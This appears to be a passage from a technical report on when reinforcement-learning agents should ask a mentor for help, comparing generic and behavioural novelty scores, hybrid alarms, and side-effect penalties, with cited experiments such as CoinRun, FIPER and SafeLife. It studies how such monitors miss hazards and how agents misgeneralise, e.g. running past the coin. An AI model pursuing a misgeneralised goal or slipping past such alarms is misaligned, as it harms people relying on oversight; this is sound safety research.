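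Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner instead of the cheese, this means training it on levels where the cheese is away from the corner until it learns to follow the cheese. In their grid worlds, agents trained with current versions of this method misgeneralised less than those trained ordinarily, but still did so sometimes. The method needs training levels where the goals conflict and the reward is reliable. Rewards may be least reliable in such unusual cases, so a misspecified objective could undermine this remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Where no such levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to asking for help as one alternative.

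The goal an agent learns depends partly on what its network learns most easily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some in one stage and some in two. They put pairs of objects into new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

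Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the goals of the two stages shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Brown and Young measured behaviour, not encoders, but their result fits a simple account of how encoders lose information. Once a network has learned one feature that is enough to earn the reward, training does little to make it learn another that always occurs with it.

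### The exact metric and the learned encoder

A variant of the delivery robot shows how this affects behavioural distances. The robot travels from a starting cell S to a junction J, where "straight" leads to the end of the corridor and "side" leads into an alcove. Either move from J ends the task. In S, "side" hits a wall and leaves the robot in place. Picking up a parcel earns a reward of 1, as the designer intends. During training the parcel is always at the end of the corridor, but afterwards somebody puts it in the alcove.

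When the robot is at J and the parcel is in the alcove, going straight earns 0 instead of the 1 it earned in training, and going sideways earns 1 instead of 0. Since the task then ends in both cases, the exact distance from J in training is 1. The distance to the finished task is also 1, because "side" earns nothing there. The distance to S is 1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 1.81. The novelty score is therefore 1, and the robot asks for help before it takes the wrong turning if the threshold is below 1.

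But the robot has to learn its distances. In the training data, the robot's position determines every reward and every next state, so an encoder that records only position and ignores the parcel can reproduce the distances between training states exactly. An encoder that also records the parcel's location can do equally well. Their scores differ only when the parcel moves. The position-only encoder then gives the new state a score of 0, and the other gives it a score of 1. Both can reach the same training loss, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases or on chance.

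If the designer had mistakenly rewarded the robot for reaching the end of the corridor, the score would also be 0, but the exact metric would be the cause. Training with parcels in both places would reveal an encoder that omits the parcel's location, because it would have to give the same output for states with different rewards. This data would not reveal the mistaken reward, which doesn't depend on the parcel.

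### The missing coin

The moved coin in CoinRun poses the same problem. Trinh and colleagues trained their agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. But once the coin was no longer at the far right, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the far right anyway. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as the mentor. The researchers ran 1,000 levels with each method for deciding when to ask the mentor.

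Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, measured for example by the probability of its most likely action or by how evenly it spread probability across actions. They did not differ significantly from one another. Two others used Deep SVDD, either on the raw image or on features from the next-to-last layer of the agent's network. Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the uncertainty methods when applied to the features, but only barely when applied to raw images. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin is too small to stand out among the backgrounds, platforms and monsters, the same problem a pixel distance has with the vase.

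With the agent's features, the detector made requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between these requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle. Its better result with those features therefore doesn't show that it detected the coin. The lack of a link may be why it only matched random requests, which also bring in the mentor early enough to guide the agent to the coin.

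To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more triggers directly on levels with moved coins, one using the raw image and the other using the agent's features. Each trigger learned from the game's reward whether to let the agent or the mentor act at each step. This training isn't realistic for a designer who doesn't know what will change, but it shows what information the inputs make available. Both triggers far outperformed all the other methods, and even the mentor playing alone.

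The two triggers requested help in very different situations. The trigger that used raw images requested help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The trigger that used the agent's features requested help on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. If the coin were present on a fifth of all steps, the overall request rates would be about 2.3 and 11.9 per cent. The feature-based trigger tended to request help near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so a trigger could earn a good deal of reward this way without detecting the coin.

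Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, and they warn against ignoring whatever is not immediately relevant to reward. The contrast between the triggers supports that conclusion only indirectly. A trigger may not use all the information in the features, and this one made requests less than half as often when the coin was present. Its requests were therefore correlated with the coin's presence, though position in the level might explain that. Training a small network to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

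These features came from training with PPO to choose actions, not from training to match a bisimulation metric. An encoder trained on such a metric could lose the coin for the reason the parcel example gives, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. It also doesn't show that keeping the whole image solves the problem, since a detector must also learn that the coin matters. Deep SVDD made little use of the coin in the raw image, whereas a trigger that could learn from moved coins used it very well.

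### Later tests of when agents ask

In their 2025 follow-up, Danesh and colleagues trained similar triggers on the test tasks of all 19 environments. In 15 of them, triggers given the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities. The advantage was larger in the video games and robot tasks, which have detailed images, than in the grid mazes, where the agent's features already captured most of what mattered. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to act alone learns little usable information about when it needs help.

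This makes the CoinRun finding look less peculiar to one game, but it doesn't isolate goal misgeneralisation. In this benchmark, the CoinRun levels become harder between training and testing, while the coin stays in its usual place. Such changes may also favour uncertainty scores, because an agent is more likely to hesitate before a difficult jump than on its way to the wrong goal. Among methods without access to the test tasks, those scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

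*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) studies how language models that write database queries and software decide whether to ask for missing information. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for asking when they needed information and for not asking otherwise. On tasks held out from training, their questions became more accurate and missed fewer gaps. A model trained only on database queries also improved on software, and vice versa. Because the training rewarded good requests directly, the models learned which gaps mattered. A robot that has only seen parcels at the end of the corridor has had no comparable training about the alcove.

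## What combining a generic and a behavioural score can achieve

The camera image still contains the coin, the parcel or the vase when an agent's features have lost it. A designer could keep a behavioural score, which posters do not affect, and add a generic score to catch what the behavioural score misses. This combination is a hybrid score, which measures novelty using both distances.

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) separates the question of whether an input resembles the training data from the question of whether the system can handle it. A generic distance addresses the first question. The second needs a measure of performance, which can be as specific as how well a delivery drone lands. A behavioural metric comes closer to answering it, but it measures performance by the training reward, and a robot that delivers on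 time gets full reward even if it breaks a vase.

### Ways to combine the scores

Write d_G for the generic distance and d_B for the behavioural one. G(s) and B(s) are the novelty scores they produce. The main combinations are:

| Rule | The agent asks when |
|---|---|
| Maximum | max(G, B) > ε |
| Minimum | min(G, B) > ε |
| Weighted sum | w·G + (1 − w)·B > ε, with w between 0 and 1 |
| Separate thresholds, either | G > ε_G or B > ε_B |
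| Separate thresholds, both | G > ε_G and B > ε_B |
| Summed distance | min over x of [d_G(s, x) + λ·d_B(s, x)] > ε |

Taking the maximum of the two scores triggers a request when either is high, while taking the minimum requires both to be high. Separate thresholds do the same with a different limit for each score. The separate limits matter because only the behavioural score grows with the size of the rewards, so rescaling the rewards can change which score is larger. Unlike these rules, the summed distance searches for a single stored state that is close to s in both respects.

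*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared similar rules for combining novelty bonuses that encourage an agent to explore: sums, products, maxima and a cycle, which uses one bonus at a time and switches at every step. The cycle was the most robust across 16 grid worlds and video games. An exploring agent gets every bonus sooner or later, but the cycle would make a poor alarm, because a robot that checks its generic score only on every second step may drive through the vase on the step in between. Yuan and colleagues also point out that one score near zero brings the whole product close to zero. Since the vase has a behavioural score of zero, a product would never trigger a request for it, however strange it looked.

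### The limit on any combination

The next argument uses only the definitions and doesn't come from a published source. Let f be any rule that combines the two scores into one number, f(G, B). Under an exact bisimulation metric, a new poster and a new vase both have B = 0 if the robot has already experienced the same cell without them. Their hybrid scores are then f(G, 0), which depends only on G.

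Suppose also that f never falls when one of the scores rises, which is true of every rule in the table that combines G and B. If the poster has a higher generic score than the vase, its hybrid score is at least as high, so any threshold low enough to trigger a request for the vase also triggers one for the poster. The minimum gives both zero, so it doesn't rank them. For every threshold on the hybrid score, there is a threshold on the generic score that triggers requests for exactly the same posters and vases. Among states with a behavioural score of zero, the hybrid therefore separates hazards from distractors no better than the generic score does.

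A rule that sometimes makes the robot less likely to ask as novelty rises could get around this. If vases have a generic score of 0.7 and posters 0.8, the robot could ask only when the score is between 0.65 and 0.75. But the designer would have to know the vase's score in advance, and the rule would treat a stranger image as a weaker reason to ask. The rule also wouldn't need the behavioural score. Training a neural network to combine the scores doesn't help, because the network would still receive only the generic score G and a behavioural score of zero. If a vase and a poster have the same generic score, no rule can tell them apart without a third signal.

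The behavioural score can still affect how the hybrid ranks these states against others, such as those in which the goal has moved.

### A thousand steps in the corridor

An invented example shows what this means for the mentor. The robot takes 1,000 steps in four kinds of state, with these scores:

| Kind of state | Steps | Generic | Behavioural | Maximum | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
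| Ordinary | 900 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Distractor | 80 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Behaviourally new | 15 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Hazard | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |

The distractors are new posters, the hazards are new vases that the reward ignores, and in the behaviourally new states the goal has moved. The robot needs help in the last two cases, so a perfect detector would make 20 requests.

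With a threshold of 0.5, the generic score and the maximum each trigger 100 requests, 80 of them needless. The behavioural score, the minimum and the mean each trigger 15 requests, none of them needless, and miss all 5 vases. To catch the vases with the mean, the designer must lower its threshold below 0.35, which also brings back all 80 false alarms because the posters score 0.4. Changing the weights doesn't help, because with a weight of w on the generic score, posters score 0.8w and vases only 0.7w.

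The choice is then between 80 false alarms and 5 broken vases. If all false alarms are equally bad and all broken vases are equally bad, the generic score is better when one broken vase is worse than 16 false alarms. This comparison leaves out the possibility that false alarms make the mentor less attentive, which could cause some of the 5 useful requests to fail as well.

An agent that asked on a random 10 per cent of steps would make about 100 requests, as the generic score does, but would ask about only 0.5 vases on average, compared with 5 for the generic score. An agent that asked on a random 1.5 per cent of steps would make about 15 requests, as the behavioural score does, and catch 0.075 vases on average, while the behavioural score catches none. The behavioural score does much better on the behaviourally new states, catching all 15, while this random agent would catch about 0.2.

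### When a hybrid helps

Now suppose the vases look stranger than the posters and have a generic score of 0.9. The robot asks when the behavioural score exceeds 0.5 or the generic score exceeds 0.85. The first condition catches the 15 behaviourally new states and the second catches the 5 vases, so the robot makes 20 requests, none of them needless.

No single threshold on either score can do this. A generic threshold low enough to flag the behaviourally new states, at 0.6, also flags the posters, at 0.8. A behavioural threshold low enough to flag the vases also flags all 900 ordinary steps, which score higher. Adding the behavioural score helps because it flags the states where the goal has moved, so the designer can raise the generic threshold above the posters.

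Separate thresholds aren't essential for this result, since a threshold of 0.85 on the maximum of the two scores, or 0.42 on their mean, gives the same 20 requests. The result depends on the vases now ranking above the posters on the generic score. Separate thresholds are easier to maintain, though. If the designer halved all the rewards, the behavioural score of the behaviourally new states would fall to 0.45 and the maximum of their two scores to 0.6, below the posters. With separate thresholds, the designer could restore the original requests by halving the behavioural threshold too.

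The designer still has to find a value like 0.85 before the robot encounters a vase. Backgrounds held out of training can guide the choice, but nothing guarantees that a vase will score higher than those backgrounds.

Danesh and colleagues tune thresholds without access to the mentor or the test tasks. They train a weakened copy of the agent on fewer tasks, let the fully trained agent act as its mentor on the training tasks, and choose the threshold that works best for this pair. In most of their 19 environments, tuning thresholds under the real test conditions did little better. But replacing the thresholds with triggers trained on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 environments, which suggests that the rules themselves were too simple. Adding a second threshold makes a rule only slightly more complex. The training tasks also contain no new vases, so tuning on them can't show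 whether the generic threshold would catch one.

### When the behavioural score isn't quite zero

A trained encoder rarely gives distances of exactly zero, and the small distances that remain can be useful. Suppose that in the original example the encoder gives new posters a behavioural score of 0.01 and new vases 0.03. A behavioural threshold of 0.02 would separate them, but used alone it would also trigger a request on each of the 900 ordinary steps, which have a behavioural score of 0.1. If the robot asks only when the generic score exceeds 0.5 and the behavioural score exceeds 0.02, it skips the ordinary steps because they look familiar and the posters because their behavioural score is too low. It then makes 20 requests, all of them warranted and all about vases, even though the vases look less strange than the posters.

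This result depends on how the encoder happened to be trained, since the exact metric gives no reason for the vase to leave a larger trace than the poster. An encoder that has seen many backgrounds might learn to suppress posters more thoroughly than objects on the floor. An encoder trained in one unchanging corridor could not have learned this, and if the scores were reversed, the same rule would trigger a question about every poster and no vase. The denoising factors that Luo and colleagues measured don't show whether the difference is reliable, since they don't cover harmful changes. A designer who wanted to rely on such traces would have to measure them on known hazards and hope that unknown ones behave similarly.

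### Comparing appearance among similar situations

The ranking argument also doesn't apply to the summed distance, because that distance isn't a function of G and B. G and B may come from two different stored states, one that looks like the present state and another that is behaviourally equivalent to it. The summed distance is small only if a single stored state is close to the present one in both respects.

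Suppose the robot has stored two images. One shows cell 1 without a vase, and the other shows cell 2 with a vase standing safely on a shelf. The robot now enters cell 1, where it finds either a new vase or a new poster. Both situations have behavioural distance 0 from the stored state in cell 1 and 1.9 from the one in cell 2. With λ = 1, the scores are:

| New in cell 1 | Generic distance to cell 1 image | Generic distance to cell 2 image | Generic score | Summed score |
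|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Poster | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The generic score ranks the poster above the vase, because the vase resembles something the robot saw in cell 2. The summed score reverses this order. Its behavioural part adds so much to the score for matching cell 2 that the search matches the new image with the one from cell 1 instead, where a vase is unusual. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot asks about the vase and ignores the poster.

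The reversal can also go the wrong way, for example if the poster previously hung in cell 2. And the poster still scores higher if it changes more of the image than the vase does, as in the earlier case of 20 per cent against 1 per cent of pixels. The summed distance changes which experiences count as comparable, but not how visual differences are measured.

Adding the generic distance to the behavioural one restores local generalisation for the whole and the broken vase, where it failed because their distance was zero. If their images differ in 1 per cent of the pixels, the summed distance is 0.01, and L = 100 is enough for this pair. The agent can then protect the vase by setting its threshold below 0.01, but it would also ask about almost every other visible change.

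### Why the vase may not stand out

A hybrid works best only if a vase looks very unfamiliar, which is hard to arrange with small objects. *Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (Huang, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simulation in 128 dimensions. The familiar data form ten clusters whose positions differ only in the first ten dimensions. The unfamiliar points lie 5 units from a cluster's centre along a single dimension. If that dimension is one of the first ten, a distance over those ten dimensions gives an AUROC of 99.13 per cent, while a distance over all 128 gives 83.95 per cent.

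The drop occurs because random variation adds up across dimensions. In this simulation, each dimension has a variance of 1, so the squared distance of a familiar point from its centre has a standard deviation of √(2n) in n dimensions. An extra displacement of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance on average, which is 5.6 standard deviations in 10 dimensions but only 1.6 in 128. A vase that affects a few features among hundreds can be lost in the ordinary variation of the rest, much as the coin was when Deep SVDD scored raw images in CoinRun.

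Measuring distance only on the relevant features would help if the designer knew which they were. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this on networks that classify photographs. They chose the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar images from a particular set of unfamiliar ones, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images could make detection worse on another. Similarly, a designer who chose features that make vases stand out could make the robot less likely to notice a scratched worktop.

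Distances based on reconstruction can also miss novelty because an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, can rebuild unfamiliar inputs too well, as Mittag and colleagues note. If the network reconstructs a new vase accurately, the vase gets a low generic score, and neither half of the hybrid detects it.

### Hybrids for image classifiers

No published study appears to have tested combining a behavioural metric with a generic distance to decide when an agent should ask for help. Liang and colleagues build a novelty score on a behavioural metric, but use it to guide exploration. The closest experiments combine other task-specific and generic signals.

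Huang and colleagues divided a trained classifier's features into a part that helps predict the class and a part that doesn't. Using the first part, their network identified the correct one of ten classes 96.12 per cent of the time. Using the second, it managed 11.2 per cent, barely better than guessing. They measured how far each new image was from the training data in each part and averaged the two scores. The unfamiliar images were either photographs of house numbers or objects from 100 other classes. The AUROCs, in per cent, were:

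| Score | House numbers | Other objects | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-relevant features | 96.14 | 90.46 | 93.30 |
| Class-irrelevant features | 98.08 | 76.14 | 87.11 |
| Average of the two scores | 98.41 | 89.95 | 94.18 |
| One distance over all features | 97.96 | 75.75 | 86.86 |

The average did best on the mixed set, beating the class-relevant score by less than one percentage point, but it did slightly worse than that score on the other objects. A single distance over all the features did worst on the mixed set. Summed distances risk the same problem, because the irrelevant features can dominate the rest unless the designer weights the two parts carefully.

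For the robot, the main limitation is that this benchmark also contains no distractors, so a score gets credit for reacting to any change. The new poster and the new vase would both belong to the class-irrelevant part, and the experiment doesn't test whether averaging can separate two such changes.

Other hybrids have had less consistent results. Li and colleagues added a distance on the classifier's features to a score based on its confidence. For some networks, the sum detected unfamiliar textures better than either score alone, but on two other sets of images it had no clear advantage. A more elaborate method that also combines features and confidence was no more consistent. One reason is that the network computes its confidence from the same features the distance uses, so confidence can't supply a distinction that the features lack. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a network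 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a distance on those features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on familiar and unfamiliar examples to find out how much information the features contained. Even with their largest network, trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on the hardest comparison. A robot's hybrid can avoid this limit by computing the generic score from the raw image, which includes the vase, but it still has to rank the vase above the posters.

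Another approach is to raise an alarm when two measures disagree. *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trains two representations of each image. Both indicate a dog for a familiar picture of a dog, but for an unfamiliar picture one may indicate a dog and the other a bag. The robot could similarly ask when its generic and behavioural scores differ widely. In the 1,000-step example, the scores differ by 0.8 for posters, 0.7 for vases, 0.3 for states with a moved goal and 0.1 for ordinary states. A threshold of 0.5 then gives 85 requests, 80 about posters and 5 about vases, and misses every moved goal. The scores differ for posters and vases for the same reason.

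### Asking when either score is high

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns from a human supervisor and hands over control if its situation is either novel or risky. The robot measures novelty by training several versions of its policy on different samples of the supervisor's demonstrations and checking how much their actions differ. It estimates risk as 1 minus the discounted probability of reaching the goal if it continues alone.

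Hoque and colleagues give a good reason for using both a novelty score and a risk estimate. Moving a spoon close to someone's mouth may be familiar to the robot and still require great precision, so a novelty score would miss the danger. The risk estimate is reliable only near states on which the robot has trained, so the novelty score covers the unfamiliar ones.

The supervisor chooses the share α of time steps on which the robot should ask. The robot sets the threshold for each signal so that a share α of its earlier states exceeds it. In similar conditions, the combined request rate then lies between α and 2α, depending on how often both signals are high at once. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, this method improved the robots' performance by 80 per cent and the people's own performance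 by 58 per cent.

These results support combining signals to help a robot complete its task, but neither signal is generic. If every version of the delivery robot's policy has learned to go straight, their actions agree in front of a new vase, so the measured novelty is low. The measured risk is low too, because the robot will reach the goal. Hoque and colleagues mention another task that needs precision, placing an object on a shelf without disturbing the things around it. Their risk measure would register the disturbance only if it prevented success or counted as failure.

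### Asking only when both are high

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, took the stricter approach. Their system, FIPER, predicts whether a robot that has learned from demonstrations is about to fail. It computes novelty by random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on familiar observations. The novelty score is the gap between their outputs, which grows on unfamiliar observations. The other signal is the uncertainty in the robot's planned movements, which FIPER measures by estimating the entropy of several plans the policy generates for the same observation. Entropy is high if the plans are scattered but low if they fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, even when the groups are far apart. FIPER adds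 up each signal over a short window of recent steps and raises the alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. They changed block sizes, target positions and other conditions so that some runs would fail. They also compared FIPER with a version that raised the alarm when either total was high:

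| Threshold | Rule | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Both | 59% | 87% |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 43% |
| Band | Both | 72% | 84% |
| Band | Either | 98% | 18% |
| Time-varying | Both | 91% | 65% |
| Time-varying | Either | 100% | 5% |

Unlike the constant threshold, the other two follow the usual rise and fall of the scores during a run, with the band set wide enough to contain most successful runs from start to finish. Requiring both signals reduced false alarms with every type of threshold but also missed more failures. With the time-varying threshold, the average of the two percentages was 78 per cent for the combined rule, compared with 67 per cent for novelty alone and 74 per cent for uncertainty alone, each with its own best settings. Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and threshold types for every method they compared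 by performance on the same five tasks, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The thresholds are set from 10 or 50 successful runs under familiar conditions. With a constant or band threshold, the chance that one signal raises a false alarm during such a run is at most a chosen value δ. The chance stays at or below δ if an alarm requires both signals, but could be as high as 2δ if either signal is enough. These limits don't apply to runs with new posters, since those conditions aren't familiar.

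FIPER is useful evidence that a second signal can filter out harmless novelty, provided that signal tends to rise when the robot is about to fail. The vase case doesn't meet that condition. The delivery robot has always gone straight and may confidently plan to do so again. Its uncertainty would then stay low, and the combined rule would block the alarm. FIPER's test would even count an alarm about the vase as a false alarm, because the robot completes its task. Römer and colleagues recommend raising an alarm on either signal when failures could endanger people or damage expensive items. But FIPER computes novelty from the policy's encoding of the image, so this would protect the vase only if the encoding still contained information about it.

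### Combining evidence over time

FIPER's window also helps reduce false alarms. When Römer and colleagues used only the current time step, most successful runs triggered an alarm. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue that many real disturbances persist, as when dust on a camera lens distorts one reading after another. Their detector, DEXTER, computes statistics from a series of observations, and a version that accumulates its scores over time needed fewer steps to detect a disturbance.

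Accumulation works well for a dirty lens, which produces more evidence at every step. It is less suited to the corridor, where a new poster may stay in view the whole time the robot is there, but a robot that first sees the vase on entering cell 1 has only one step to ask before breaking it.

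## Signals that could tell a hazard from a distractor

Neither a generic nor a behavioural score gives a robot the information it needs to ask about the vase but not the poster. The robot could compare the effects of acting with those of doing nothing, consider other rewards the designer might have meant, focus on the features it can control, or learn from the mentor which features matter.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

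Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes what an agent could still achieve. The designer supplies N auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_N, which need not describe anything the designer wants. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ as well as possible. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract a penalty from the training reward R:

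R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Here ∅ means doing nothing, which for the delivery robot is "stay", and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose R₁ gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the poster is red. The robot can't influence the poster, so its expected total is the same whether it stays or goes straight, and the difference between the two values is zero. The difference is also zero for a poster the robot has never seen, because that poster is on the wall in both cases.

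Suppose R₂ is 1 on every step when the vase in cell 1 is whole, including the current step. With γ = 0.9, staying and going around are each worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going straight is worth only 1, because it breaks the vase before the next step. The difference from staying is 9 for going straight and 0 for going around. With these two auxiliary rewards and λ = 0.1, the penalty for going straight is 0.1 · 9/2 = 0.45, so the robot learns to go around.

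The average difference can also serve as an alarm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. Used this way, the average is an impact score that doesn't depend on whether the vase is new. It is 4.5 even for a kind of vase the robot broke every day in training, which no plain novelty score can flag. If the vase is already broken, the score is zero.

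The robot's own movement can raise the score too. Let R₃ give a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in cell 1. The corridor is one-way, so a robot that leaves cell 1 permanently loses this reward, and the difference is 9 whether it breaks the vase or goes around it. If the robot could drive back, the difference would be only 0.9. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most k steps, the states' values under any reward between 0 and 1 differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For k = 1 the limit is 1, compared with 10 for changes the agent can't undo. The impact score therefore tracks irreversibility, so crushing a dry leaf on the floor may raise an alarm just as breaking a vase does.

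### The SafeLife experiment

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which coloured cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Agents earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The agents could also disturb fragile green patterns without affecting their reward. The side-effect score compared where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent.

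The researchers used a single auxiliary reward and did not design it by hand. An agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. They trained a network to compress the resulting images into one number each, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning the corresponding Q-values, then trained on the game's reward minus the penalty. An agent trained with PPO on the game's reward alone served as the comparison:

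| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method penalised every cell that differed from its initial state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task it usually earned no reward, probably because the yellow cells, like posters, changed the scene whatever the agent did, and the penalty counted those changes too.

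Surprisingly, one arbitrary reward worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers what an agent can achieve under many rewards at once, so the drop shows up in almost any of them. They couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one. The results also depended heavily on the penalty strength, λ. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts λ after each observed loss, which keeps the long-run loss rate near a chosen target but requires somebody to notice the losses.

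The experiment supports AUP as a penalty more than as an alarm, because it counts side effects over whole episodes and doesn't test whether the score rose just before the agent disturbed a pattern. Turner and colleagues also evaluated the main agents on the levels they had trained on. The poster's effect cancels exactly only if the Q-values are exact. If a network has never processed a particular poster, its errors for "straight" and "stay" may differ, which would bring back the false alarm.

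### Future tasks and the choice of baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. They reward the agent for keeping future tasks achievable:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and each task consists of reaching one particular state. If reaching it from s takes n steps, Vᵢ(s) = γⁿ. The factor β sets the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before it. With γ = 0.9, if the robot could put flowers in the vase in three steps, that task has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Once the vase is broken, the task's value is 0.

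This basic version can make an agent interfere with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a person eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, which makes every future task involving the dish impossible. The agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent this. To avoid such interference, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and run it in parallel from the start of the episode. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the baseline would need n′, the task counts for the smaller of γⁿ and γ^(n′). Doing nothing would leave the dish to be eaten, so saving it earns no extra reward. A janitor replacing a poster doesn't affect the comparison either, because the poster would also be replaced under the baseline.

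The researchers compared these rewards with one for being able to return to the starting state. The figures are average numbers of interferences (in the sushi restaurant) or side effects (in the other worlds) per episode. The box puzzle is the one from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and in the last two worlds boxes stand between the agent and some coins:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
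|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| The same with a baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Returning to the start fails as a goal once the task requires something irreversible, because the agent can no longer return and further side effects make no difference to that goal. The exact future-task method handles this, but its learned approximation still causes about one side effect per episode in the hardest world. These tests used small grids, and the method has not yet been shown to work on anything like a camera image.

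At every step, AUP compares acting with doing nothing from that step on, while the future-task method compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that opens a door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so a stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door, whereas a comparison from the beginning does. But Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing from the beginning can reward an agent for undoing its own work, such as putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it.

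A stepwise comparison helps an alarm avoid repeated questions. If the mentor approves an irreversible change, a comparison from the beginning still registers it on every later step, so the robot may keep asking about something already settled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline partly to avoid penalising one action several times.

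Inaction can also be dangerous. As Lindner and colleagues note, a car on a motorway crashes if its controller does nothing, so an alarm based on deviation from inaction would go off when the controller steers but not when it stops steering. A designer can choose a reference other than inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action, which may come from an established policy, but the method requires a measure of harm.

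These methods also miss some things that people value. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that both protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people around it. Suppose the new poster is a sign announcing an exam, and the robot's motor is loud enough to disturb the candidates. The sign stays on the wall whether or not the robot moves, and the disturbance doesn't show up in the robot's camera image, so the impact score treats this hazard the same as an ordinary poster.

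### The largest distance over several rewards

A designer could instead keep the behavioural metric but compute it for several rewards. Let 𝓡 be a set containing the training reward and some alternatives, and let d_r be the bisimulation metric for reward r. The new distance is

d_max(s, t) = max over r in 𝓡 of d_r(s, t).

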